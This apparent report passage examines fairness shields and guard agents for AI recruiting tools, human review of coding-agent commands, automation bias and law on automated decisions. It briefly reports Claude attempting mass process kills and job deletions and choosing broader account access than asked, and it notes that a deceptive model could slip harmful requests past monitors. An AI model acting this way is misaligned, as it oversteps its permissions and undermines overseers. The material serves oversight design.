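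4 × (share of jobs given to men − 0.5)²

If men have received 60% of the jobs so far, the shield reverses a decision to hire another man 4% of the time, rising to 36% if they have received 80%. In tests with 500 decisions, the average final gap was 2.6 points, compared with 7.2 for the earlier shield that takes past decisions into account. But the new shield reversed about 25 decisions on average, compared with about six for the earlier one. It would also be hard to explain to a finalist that he lost the job because of a random draw.

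### Guard agents

A guard agent is a separate agent that looks for one kind of bias. *Value-Preserving Architectures for Agentic AI Systems* (Pesare, Hose and colleagues, 2026) proposes running guard agents only for tasks where fairness is at stake. The main agent first writes a plan without acting on it. A coordinator reads the plan and chooses which guards to run, such as one for gender bias and another for religious bias. The guards correct the plan if they can and otherwise send it to a person.

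In the proposal's recruiting example, the main agent ranks a man above a woman whose experience fits the job better. The gender guard flags the ranking, and the recruiter picks the woman. The proposal leaves open how the guard would detect that gender influenced the ranking. If it only reads the agent's explanation, it will miss unstated influences, as any text filter does. It could rerun the ranking with the names changed, but then it would have to account for rankings that flip at random between runs. The coordinator can also make a mistake, such as treating "summarize these applicants" as a routine writing task, so that no guard checks the summaries later used to decide who gets an interview.

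### Tests on working agents

None of these studies tested its method on an agent that used tools over many steps, as the recruiting agent does:

| Method | What the researchers tested it on | Does the applicant's group determine whether a decision changes? |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness reward model | Language models judging defendants, comments and biographies | No |
| Anti-bias instructions and activation edits | Language models screening one résumé at a time | No |
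| Reruns with another name | Single model calls, as an audit and not a live check | No, if a person reviews the case on its merits |
| Batch holds | Not tested in these studies | No, if the program only delays the letters |
| Fairness shields, including energy shields | Conventional classifiers and simulations | Yes |
| Guard agents | No experiment | Depends on how the guard corrects the plan |

Shields have the strongest guarantee. It should also hold for an agent, as long as every decision passes through the shield, because it doesn't depend on how the agent reaches its decisions. The loss of accuracy may differ for an agent, since it depends on which decisions the shield reverses. It is uncertain whether the activation edit would keep reducing bias over a long run, because the agent rereads its own notes and tool results at every step.

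### The objection to changing outcomes by group

A shield can treat two equally qualified people differently because they belong to different groups. In the example with 10 applicants, the ninth was invited because she was a woman, and a man with the same record and recommendation would have been rejected. US lawyers might call this disparate treatment, the same fault that tests with matched résumés are meant to detect. A company could therefore break the law while trying to reduce its legal risk.

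A shield also can't identify which applicants the agent treated unfairly. If the agent has taken 3 points off every woman's score, the shield may invite some women who didn't deserve an interview and leave out others who did. It can also reverse decisions when the agent has made no mistakes. In the earlier example, an agent with perfect judgment invites the 50 qualified women and 30 qualified men out of 100 of each. With a maximum gap of 10 points, the shield would have to reverse at least 10 of its correct decisions.

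One reply is that a monitor can track the same rates without changing anyone's outcome. When the gap between them passes the limit, the monitor holds the unsent letters and alerts a person, who looks for the cause. This reviewer can compare applicants for the same job and rerun close cases under other names. If the cause is the rule about career breaks, the company can drop the rule and rescore everyone, both men and women.

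This avoids the most direct form of the objection, but if the reviewer looks again only at rejected women, those women get a second chance that rejected men don't. Cano and colleagues suggest that a shield could adjust the AI's recommendations before a human expert sees them. A person would still make the final decision, but the recommendation would still depend on the applicant's group, and the expert may not know that the shield changed it.

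Pausing also means losing the shield's guarantee. The monitor can stop the letters, but the gap closes only if the reviewer finds the cause and the company fixes it.

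## How well people catch dangerous actions and biased advice

Pausing the letters and alerting a reviewer helps only if the reviewer notices what is wrong. A programmer who approves a coding agent's commands has the same job. Researchers have tested people in both roles, and in most tests people let through a large share of what they should have stopped.

### One dangerous command

In August 2026, a week before making auto mode the default in Claude Code, Anthropic published an experiment on how well people review commands. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and approved or rejected the agent's requests as they came up. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what the evaluation was about.

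Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced by a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. No dangerous command ever ran. The testers rejected 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode, whose classifier reviews commands in the user's place, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic's counts also show how the verdicts overlapped:

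| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The gap is too large to be due to chance. The table also shows that adding a person to the classifier would have helped little. Testers rejected only six of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. Testers and the classifier tended to miss the same commands, as two filters often do. If their mistakes had been independent, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116.

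Testers rejected about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Some of the testers' decline could be a selection effect, because testers who approve everything without stopping to read get through more prompts. Randomly timing the dangerous command would reduce this problem, but Anthropic doesn't say how the timing was chosen.

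### How far the result carries over

Anthropic sells Claude Code and has a commercial interest in this result. The same announcement reports that auto mode users on its business plans ship about 25% more code changes. An outside vendor recorded the answers, which offers some protection, but the choice of commands matters more. If the commands resembled the dangers already named in the classifier's policy, the 89% figure would overstate how well the classifier handles other dangers.

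The testers also had nothing to lose by approving a bad command, since they weren't working on their own systems. That may have made them careless, but knowing they were being evaluated should have made them more careful. The rate for programmers at work could therefore be higher or lower than 13.6%, though it would have to be more than six times as high to match auto mode's.

Using an unfamiliar project also removed one of the main advantages a user has over a classifier. In Ji and colleagues' test, auto mode's classifier couldn't check which job belonged to the user, but a programmer may know which job is hers. Anthropic's experiment used clearly dangerous commands, so it can't show whether users or classifiers would do better when the danger depends on what the user meant.

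The experiment measured only misses, so a tester who rejected everything would have scored 100%. A full comparison would also need the share of harmless commands that the testers rejected.

Simon Willison agreed that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but pointed out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have gone through. He prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm. Vonk (2026), in *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code*, had already chosen auto mode for all his own work, but was concerned that a default also applies to people who never thought about the choice.

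### Approvals in ordinary use

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's August figures. In March the company put it at 93%. Anthropic takes the high rate as a sign that many users click without reading. The rate alone is weak evidence of that, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of commands if one in 1,000 were harmful.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, which suggests that they read plans more closely. But a plan also gives them more to disagree with. A user may reject a safe plan because she wants the work done another way, so the difference in rejection rates doesn't measure attention alone.

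Many users turn off some or all permission prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands to run without asking, and 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. OpenAI found similar habits in its internal use of Codex. Trębacz and colleagues report that a sizable minority of users allowed every command beginning with "python", and that one had permanently allowed a command that starts Codex in its unrestricted "yolo" mode. Auto mode adds a review for people who had turned off the checks.

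Developers who review code carefully don't always check an agent's actions as carefully. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who didn't. The survey relied on volunteers describing their own habits, so it can't show whether knowing about incidents changed their behavior.

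Sometimes the approval prompt doesn't give the user enough information to make a good decision. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 incident reports and found that problems with user review contributed to the incidents in 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effects.

### Harm in flagged sessions

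In Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions, mentioned earlier, serious unrequested harm occurred in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. Harm counted as serious if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a production database, but the gap held at every severity level Anthropic tested.

The comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and because the flagging itself could create a gap between the modes. Suppose 10,000 sessions run in each mode and 24 in each group cause serious harm. If the safety systems flag 381 manual sessions and 1,000 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, then 6.3% of flagged manual sessions and 2.4% of flagged auto mode sessions are harmful, even though the modes are equally safe.

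The comparison could also understate auto mode's advantage, because the agent can work longer without interruption, which gives it more chances to cause harm in each session. Anthropic could get a clearer answer by randomly assigning some users to each mode.

### Everyday tasks instead of commands

People did better in an independent experiment with plainer descriptions and a shorter session. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) recruited people who didn't work in software. The 113 included in the analysis supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. Eleven of its 18 actions were necessary. The other seven, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond the assigned tasks.

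| Arrangement | Participants | Average prompts | Unauthorized actions blocked |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Person decides on every action | 34 | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| Model approves some actions, person decides on the rest | 44 | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| Person sets rules in advance: allow, ask or never | 35 | 10.9 | 39.6% |

People who decided on every action stopped a share more than four times as large as Anthropic's testers did. They had more reason to stay alert, since seven of the 18 requests were unauthorized and the study took only about 11 minutes. They may also have welcomed some of the unauthorized actions, since 30 of the 34 participants approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight. Excluding that call, they still approved about a third of the unauthorized requests.

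The middle row shows a common proposal, in which a model screens the actions and asks a person about the doubtful ones. The model escalated all seven unauthorized actions, but participants approved 46% of them. Reducing the prompts from 18 to 10 didn't make people noticeably stricter.

Rules set in advance protected people least, mainly because participants seldom decided beforehand whether to allow an action. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved 133 of the 199 unauthorized actions they were asked about. Firm rules can still work, as the 16 "never" rules automatically blocked 31 unauthorized actions. Yan recruited some of the participants who set rules later, without random assignment, so this group's result is less certain than the others.

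### Biased recommendations about applicants

A biased hiring recommendation can be harder to recognize than a dangerous command, because each recommendation may name a qualified person. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, a University of Washington study, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested whether people correct this kind of bias. The 528 participants were in the United States, and most had little or no hiring experience.

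Each participant saw five résumés for a job and had four minutes to choose three applicants. Two of the qualified applicants had names and activities that suggested a White man, and two suggested a Black, Asian or Hispanic man, depending on the participant's group. The fifth applicant was plainly unqualified. The researchers had selected résumés of similar quality for the four qualified applicants, so merit couldn't explain a preference for the White applicants or for the other two.

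Participants chose once without AI and three times with simulated recommendations. A valid choice had to include two applicants from one group and one from the other. The table gives the results for high-status jobs, along with the impact ratio that these choices imply:

| AI recommendations | Share favoring White applicants | Participants who chose more White applicants | Impact ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
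| None | – | 49% | 0.99 |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% | 0.98 |
| Moderately favor White applicants | 74% | 75% | 0.71 |
| Only White applicants | 100% | 90% | 0.58 |
| Moderately favor non-White applicants | 26% | 25% | 0.71 |
| Only non-White applicants | 0% | 9% | 0.57 |

With moderate bias, people reproduced the AI's preference almost exactly. When the AI recommended only one group, they resisted a little but still followed it about 90% of the time. Either level of bias would fail the four-fifths rule, whichever group the AI favored. For low-status jobs, people followed one-sided recommendations about 85% of the time.

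People who said the recommendations were poor still followed them to some extent, and experience with hiring made no clear difference. But the setup made agreement easy, because the qualified applicants were about equally good, so the recommendation could break the tie, and nobody's job or business depended on the result.

Professionals followed AI advice much less in an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in 2023 for *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. The applicants were real people who had completed an arithmetic task and a game about repaying money. Each professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs and was paid according to how one of those chosen applicants had performed.

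The researchers randomly divided the professionals into three groups of similar size. One decided alone, one used a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and one used a "generic" AI that strongly favored men and somewhat favored Germans. Both AIs showed how each characteristic affected an applicant's grade. The researchers told the group using the generic AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

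Professionals chose the applicant the AI favored only about 55% of the time, even when the AI graded that applicant two points above the other. They followed the fair AI no more often than the discriminatory one. Most would have earned more by always following the AI's advice.

Yet the advice changed whom professionals chose. Those working alone somewhat favored women. With the fair AI this preference disappeared, and with the generic AI it turned into discrimination against women. The generic AI also led to discrimination against Italian applicants, while the fair AI did not reduce bias by nationality.

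A biased AI can matter even if it has only a small influence on each decision, because it pushes many decisions in the same direction. Suppose reviewers choose between one man and one woman for each interview slot, and biased advice raises the man's chance from 50% to 55%. Even though the reviewers ignore the advice most of the time, the impact ratio (the women's selection rate divided by the men's) falls from 1 to 45/55, or 0.82.

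The two studies differ too much to show whether professional experience explains the weaker influence. The European professionals chose between applicants with visible differences, had money at stake and knew how their AI worked. The American participants chose between similar applicants, had little time and were not warned about bias. Neither study used an agent that reads files and argues for its recommendation, which might persuade people more than a grade does.

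### When the agent argues its case

An agent can influence which option experts choose even when neither is wrong. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 specialists in estimating cause and effect to analyze farm data with Claude Code and decide whether a fictional cooperative should expand or end an advisory program. During the analysis, the specialists made four choices between defensible methods, such as measuring crop yield by land area or by money spent.

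For each choice, a coin flip determined which method the agent would favor. The agent gave honest arguments, and the analysts didn't know its preference was random. They chose its preferred method 86% of the time, versus 50% expected by chance. The agent's preference for expanding or ending the program had a smaller effect on the final recommendation (17 percentage points), which narrowly missed statistical significance.

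When they explained their choices afterward, 77% of the analysts repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. A reviewer's written explanation may therefore be poor evidence of how much the agent influenced the decision.

Some of this deference may have been sensible. According to 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial, 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws, compared with 6% of those done with it. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) notes that the trial was small and that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. But an effect this large on the choice of method is unlikely to be due to chance.

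### Approval fatigue and automation bias

Approval fatigue is a loss of attention after many similar requests. A tired programmer, for example, may approve a command without reading it. Automation bias is a tendency to accept a machine's recommendation too readily, and it can occur with a single recommendation. A recruiter who is rested and reads every résumé attentively may still give too much weight to the agent's ranking.

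Fatigue does not seem to explain all the errors in these experiments. Wilson and colleagues showed each participant only three sets of recommendations, too few to tire them. In Anthropic's experiment, the share of dangerous commands that testers caught fell from 17% to 5%, which fits approval fatigue, but they were already missing about 83% early in the session. Those early misses may have come from old habits, trust in the agent, low stakes or trouble understanding the command.

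The European professionals often ignored advice that would have earned them more money. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, and they found no general automation bias. People can reject good advice in one case and accept biased advice in another, especially when the biased advice matches their own preferences.

People can miss defects even when they actively check an agent's work. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervising agents ran tests and inspected the output, but still failed to produce the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence stayed about the same across tasks, even though their success at finding defects varied widely.

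### What reduces each problem

The most direct remedy for approval fatigue is to ask for approval less often. Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex stops for human approval about 200 times less often with Auto-review than in manual mode, but they don't report whether users examine the remaining requests more carefully. Yan's experiment showed no sign that users did so when prompts fell from 18 to 10, though that is a much smaller reduction.

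Companies can also ask users to approve a whole plan instead of each step, as in systems described in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). Users rejected 39% of Claude's plans, which suggests that people engage with the plans but doesn't show that they catch more harm. A user could also approve a sensible plan that the agent later carries out badly.

Better approval prompts might help too. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests showing whether an action can be undone. For a rejection letter, the prompt could say that sending is permanent and show the applicant's name and the full text. This should help most when people miss a danger because the prompt doesn't show it, and less when they have stopped reading the prompts.

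Summaries can also mislead reviewers. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Google DeepMind researchers anticipate attacks designed to tire reviewers or show them harmless-looking summaries. Misleading summaries would be less of a risk if the host program supplied the facts, as Claude Code sometimes does for its classifier.

Changing or removing the AI's advice reduced automation bias most clearly. Participants in the Washington study chose both groups equally when they had no AI or a neutral one, and the fair AI in the European study removed the gender gap. Warnings and explanations did not stop the generic AI from influencing professionals, though the study didn't test whether the AI would have influenced them more without these measures.

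Wilson and colleagues also tried a test of unconscious associations between race and status, similar to those used in workplace bias training. Taking it before reviewing résumés seemed to shift choices away from common stereotypes by about 13%. The overall pattern was statistically significant, but none of the individual comparisons was, so the result is promising but needs to be tested again.

Another proposal is to ask reviewers for their opinion before showing them the agent's advice. This might help them notice when the advice changes their mind, but may not prevent the change. In the trial with analysts, those who had already taken a position were 53 percentage points more likely to switch when the agent's advice contradicted it than when the advice agreed. If recruiters recorded their own decisions first, the company could at least count how often the agent's advice changed them, and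 for which applicants.

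## Why high-stakes decisions still need a person

In some tests people approve most of the dangerous commands they see, and in others they copy biased advice. So a general claim that people are more careful than software can't justify human review. Four narrower reasons are stronger, but none justifies asking a person about everything.

The companies that build action checks also acknowledge their limits. Anthropic wrote that auto mode is "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure" and that it is arguably a step backward for someone who already checks every action carefully. Trębacz and colleagues wrote that OpenAI's Auto-review "should not be treated as a guarantee of security". They also warned that a model hiding its intentions could write a harmless-looking request, or do damage inside the sandbox, where Auto-review doesn't check its actions.

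### A rare miss can be permanent

At Anthropic, Claude once tried to stop processes across roughly 2,000 pods (groups of running programs). It also queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of chips. Anthropic reports that auto mode flagged the commands before they ran. But a filter that catches 90% of such commands would still miss one in ten.

A large possible loss justifies review only if the reviewer would catch the mistake. Let p be the chance that an action is harmful even though the filter passed it, c the share of such actions the reviewer would stop, and H the harm in working time. Then:

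average time saved by one review = p × c × H

Suppose one in 10,000 actions that the filter allows is harmful. If a harmful action takes 20 hours to repair, the average loss is about seven seconds per action, and even a perfect reviewer could save no more than that. If the repair takes 2,000 hours, the average loss is 12 minutes. A reviewer who stops 5% of the harmful actions the filter missed, about the share in Anthropic's experiment, saves an average of 0.6 minutes per action. A reviewer who stops half of them saves six minutes, so five minutes of careful reading is worthwhile.

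Making an action reversible is often better than having a person review it. If a backup cuts the time needed to repair a deletion from 2,000 hours to 20, the deletion no longer needs a reviewer. Delaying outgoing email by an hour lets a recruiter recall a letter. But a backup can't help an applicant once the company has hired someone else.

### Facts outside the record

A person may have information that the agent and its filter lack. A programmer may recognize her own job on a shared computing cluster, and a recruiter may learn from a phone call that an applicant took a career break to care for a parent.

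An agent's lack of facts justifies human review in only some cases, because the host program can supply many of the missing facts. A reviewer who reads only the agent's summary knows less than the agent does, but she can add information by looking beyond the file, for instance by asking the applicant a question. PANELFIT's *Right to obtain human intervention on the part of the controller*, a guide to EU data protection rules, tells reviewers to assess all the relevant data, including anything the affected person adds.

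### Permission that nobody has given

A classifier can't infer a decision that the user never made. A programmer who types "clean up old branches" may not have thought about the shared server, in which case the classifier can't tell from her message what she wants done there. In another of Anthropic's cases, a user asked for read-only billing access and Claude chose a role with full control of the account. Auto mode caught the mismatch because the request was specific. If the user had asked only for "access to billing", someone would have had to ask which role they meant.

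The person makes the decision, so it is important to ask someone with the authority to make it. A programmer, for example, can approve deleting her own computing job but not a colleague's.

People can also give permission in advance. A recruiter could write a rule that lets the agent send invitations but only draft rejections. But such rules cover only the situations people foresee, and Yan's participants seldom decided in advance.

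### Someone who can answer for the decision

A person affected by a decision may want to know the reason, correct a mistake and have someone change the result. *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a judgment of the EU's highest court (the CJEU), shows how hard this can be. A lender refused OQ a loan after the German credit agency SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA told OQ her credit score but treated the factors behind it as a trade secret, and said its clients made the actual decisions. The clients generally couldn't explain the score either, because they didn't have the details.

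This reason applies even if agents are more accurate than people. If an agent made half as many mistakes as a recruiter, the applicants it wrongly rejected would still need somebody who could reopen their cases.

It supports a right of appeal more clearly than it supports a check before every decision. But an appeal can come too late, and people who don't suspect a mistake won't file one. Naming a responsible person can also do harm if she has only 10 seconds per case, because she takes the blame for errors she had no real chance to prevent.

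### Review in name only

Critics of human review argue that inattentive reviewers add delay and give everyone false assurance. They can point to the US health insurer Cigna. ProPublica's *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023) reported that the company's doctors denied more than 300,000 payment requests in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software flagged claims in which the diagnosis didn't match Cigna's list of accepted reasons for a test or procedure, and doctors signed the denials in batches without opening patients' files.

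Reviewing 300,000 denials takes 100 hours at 1.2 seconds each. At five minutes each, it would take 25,000 hours, or the full-time work of about 75 doctors for two months. A company that can't afford this could pay the cheapest claims without review, or deny fewer claims.

Cigna disputed the account. It said the software was a simple sorting tool that sped up payment. It also said nobody lost care because the reviews took place after treatment, but patients could still have to pay the bill.

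Patients sued in July 2023, and in March 2025 a federal judge in California let part of the case proceed. Since January 2025, California law has allowed only doctors and other licensed professionals to deny care as medically unnecessary. But the law sets no minimum time for a decision, so a doctor who signs without reading could still be hard to challenge.

The critics are right about the quick, repeated approvals that Cigna's doctors and Anthropic's testers made, in which agreeing took one click. A recruiter who opens 30 files a week and writes down her own decision on each before seeing the agent's is doing a different task. In Claude Code, people reject a larger share of plans than of permission prompts, which fits this distinction.

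Giving people fewer cases to review isn't enough, judging by the experiments of Yan and of Wilson and colleagues. The review also has to change what people see and when they decide. Neither experiment tested this kind of review, so a company that adopts it should measure whether it works.

### European law

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives online recruiting without human intervention as an example. The Court of Justice of the EU treats the article as a prohibition in principle, so a company can break it even if no applicant complains.

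The article exempts decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorized by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. A company relying on contract or consent must at least let the person have a human intervene, give their view and contest the decision.

The SCHUFA ruling made it harder for a company to avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions by having an employee sign whatever the software recommends. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The CJEU held that where a score plays such a determining role, calculating it is already an automated decision.

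A vendor that scores applicants for employers could be in SCHUFA's position if the employers nearly always reject low scorers. The ruling applies less directly to an employer that runs its own agent, because the CJEU was partly concerned with a gap in protection that arises when one company calculates the score and another acts on it. But an employer whose recruiters always follow the agent's score will find it hard to argue that the recruiters make the decisions.

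Article 22 may change, because the European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR in November 2025. In *The Digital Omnibus*, the digital rights group EDRi welcomed an early draft by the member states that dropped a proposal to weaken the article. The April compromise text described in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026) keeps the prohibition but would let a company treat an automated decision as "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made it. Employers could then claim that exception more easily. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that the member states agreed on their negotiating position in October and that talks can start once the European Parliament has settled its own. Until the institutions agree, the existing article applies.

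The EU's AI Act also sets rules for how companies design high-risk systems. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people who oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The article does not require them to review every decision. But if a system identifies people remotely from biometric data such as their faces, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

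Gaudeul and colleagues' experiment with a warning suggests that making reviewers aware of automation bias may achieve little. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the law focuses on the companies providing AI systems and doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. It also describes difficulties in enforcing the law's awareness requirement.

Article 14 doesn't yet apply to hiring. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that lawmakers postponed the duties for high-risk systems from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as employment, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

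Under the amending regulation, published on EUR-Lex, a hiring system already in use before the relevant date comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterward. Public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if the design doesn't change. A private employer could therefore keep using an older recruiting agent without meeting Article 14, but Article 22 of the GDPR already applies to the agent.

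### US law

The United States has no general counterpart to Article 22. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor test the tools each year. Employers must publish selection rates and impact ratios by sex, race and ethnicity, and notify candidates at least 10 business days before using a tool. The law sets no passing score and doesn't require a person to review rejections.

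The city's definition covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule human conclusions. This also creates an odd incentive, because an employer can avoid the audit by arguing that its recruiter has the final word, even if she agrees with the agent every time. Enforcement has been weak as well. In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller found at least 17 possible violations among 32 companies for which the city had found only one.

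State laws differ on what counts as discrimination. Since January 1, 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating, and has required them to tell workers and applicants when they use AI. A Texas law that took effect the same day covers intentional discrimination, and a disparate impact alone doesn't prove intent. A rule that screens out applicants with career breaks could therefore violate the Illinois law but not the Texas one.

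California's privacy rules come closest to defining real human review. From January 1, 2027, businesses that use automated technology for significant decisions, including hiring, must give notice, explain how they used it and, in some cases, let people opt out. The rules don't apply if a person is truly involved in the decision, meaning she knows how to interpret the output, considers other relevant information and has the authority to change the result. Someone who signs a batch of rejections without reading them wouldn't meet that test.

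Colorado passed a broader act in 2024 that included a right to appeal to a person. In 2025 the legislature postponed its start to June 30, 2026 amid arguments about narrowing it, so an employer there needs to check the text now in force. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, although such an order can't repeal them.

### Which cases go to a person

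A company can decide which cases need a person by asking how much harm a mistake would do, whether anyone could undo it, and how uncertain the decision is. Harm and reversibility should come first, because an agent can be confident and wrong. A serious case should go to a reviewer even if the agent's confidence score is high. Uncertainty can be a reason to send other cases too, for example when the agent's decision changes between identical requests.

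For the recruiting agent, the rules could look like this:

| Proposed action | Why it matters | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Take notes on an application | Has no effect until someone uses the notes | Agent |
| Invite an applicant to interview | The interview can correct a mistake | Agent, with a sample checked later |
| Reject an applicant who lacks a required license | Serious, but depends on one checkable fact | Recruiter, after confirming the fact |
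| Reject an applicant for any other reason | Serious, and hard to undo once the company fills the job | Recruiter, after a full review |
| Answer an applicant who contests a rejection | May depend on facts outside the file | A second recruiter |
| Send applicants' files outside the company, or delete them | Nobody can reliably undo it | The person responsible for the data |

Each week, 40 applications lead to nine invitations, which leaves the recruiter 31 rejections to review. At five minutes each, the reviews take about two hours and 35 minutes.

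A company with 100 times as many applications would need about 258 hours a week, the work of more than six full-time recruiters. It could reduce the load by stating the license requirement clearly in the advertisement or by closing applications earlier. It might also let the agent send the simplest rejections, with an easy way to appeal, though in the EU this would require one of Article 22's exceptions.

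### How the review works

The recruiter should judge the application before learning what the agent decided. The host program can arrange this in five steps:

1. It holds the rejection and opens the original application next to the job's requirements. It hides the applicant's name, the agent's score and the draft letter.
2. The recruiter chooses to invite, reject or ask for more information, and notes which requirement settled the matter.
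3. The program then shows the agent's decision and reasons, along with any warning, such as a result that changed when the program reran the application under another name.
4. The recruiter makes the final decision. If she switches from inviting to rejecting, she records what changed her mind, and a second recruiter looks at the case.
5. The program shows the exact letter and recipient, with a reminder that nobody can recall the letter once it goes out.

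The fourth step exists because advice can still sway people who have already formed an opinion, as the trial with analysts showed. The second recruiter should therefore see the application without the agent's argument.

Hiding the name can reduce the recruiter's own bias, but other details in the application may still suggest the applicant's group. Reviewing every full rejection, rather than only those of women, gives every group the same second chance.

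The recruiter also needs the power to overturn the agent without a manager's approval, contact the applicant, and stop all unsent letters if she suspects a wider fault. Cigna's doctors had the formal authority to approve a claim, but they had no chance of finding a reason to in 1.2 seconds. A target for speed, or for agreement with the agent, would put the recruiter in much the same position.

The same order suits a coding agent's rare dangerous actions. Before the agent deletes records from a production database, the program could list the affected records and the available backups, ask the engineer what she expects to lose, and only then show the command. If her answer doesn't match what the command would do, the program holds the deletion.

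### Checking the reviewers

The company can measure the recruiter's attention by planting made-up applications among the real ones. Each week it might add one qualified applicant and one clearly unqualified applicant, both marked as rejected by the agent. Without the unqualified applicant, a recruiter who overturned every rejection would get a perfect score. The recruiter should know that some applications are tests, but not which ones, and the company must keep the tests out of its hiring statistics.

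After 20 weeks, the recruiter has seen 20 wrongly rejected test applicants. If she reverses 16 of those rejections, her catch rate is 80%, with a 95% interval of about 58% to 92%. This estimate is precise enough to identify a reviewer who approves everything, but not to compare two careful ones. A company that needs an answer sooner can plant more test cases in the first weeks. It can also submit copies of one application months apart under different names to check whether she treats them alike.

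Planted cases resemble only the mistakes somebody thought of, so the company also needs samples of real decisions. A second recruiter can judge some rejected applications without knowing the first recruiter's verdict. The company also needs to sample the invitations that the agent sends without a person's review. If 2% of them are mistakes, a sample of 50 has a 64% chance of including at least one, and a sample of 150 has a 95% chance. At nine invitations a week, collecting even 50 takes more than five weeks.

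Timing records cost little and would have revealed Cigna's problem at once. A decision made in two seconds shows that nobody read the file. However, timing records can't confirm that somebody did read it, since a file can stay open for five minutes unread.

If the catch rate falls, the company should first reduce the recruiter's load or improve what the program shows her, since a warning to pay more attention is unlikely to work for long. The company should compare selection rates after the review as well as before it, because the recruiter can add bias that the agent didn't have.

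### Oversight that loosens in stages

Close review at the start can provide the evidence to justify less review later. Suppose a clinic lets an AI prescribe acne medication without a doctor's visit, but only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

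These stages are appropriate here because the stakes are low. If the physician finds no mistakes in the first 100 cases, the error rate could still be as high as about 3.6%, the upper end of a standard 95% interval. After 500 cases without a mistake, that upper end falls to about 0.7%. A 3.6% error rate may be tolerable when the usual harm is irritated skin, but not for a drug that can damage the liver. These figures also hold only if the physician catches every mistake, so the clinic needs planted cases as much as the recruiting company does.

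The recruiting agent could follow a similar path for invitations. The recruiter would approve the first 100 before they were sent, check the next 400 after they were sent, and then check only a sample. The company should set a maximum error rate for each stage in advance, so that the agent can't advance just by handling enough applications. The recruiter should decide all rejections at every stage, because a good record on invitations is weak evidence that the agent doesn't turn away qualified people.

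Trębacz and colleagues want agents eventually to have the same permissions as employees, but say that today's agents aren't ready. Any progress toward that goal should be reversible. When the company replaces an agent's model, the agent should return to the first stage, because the new model can favor a different group than the old one did.
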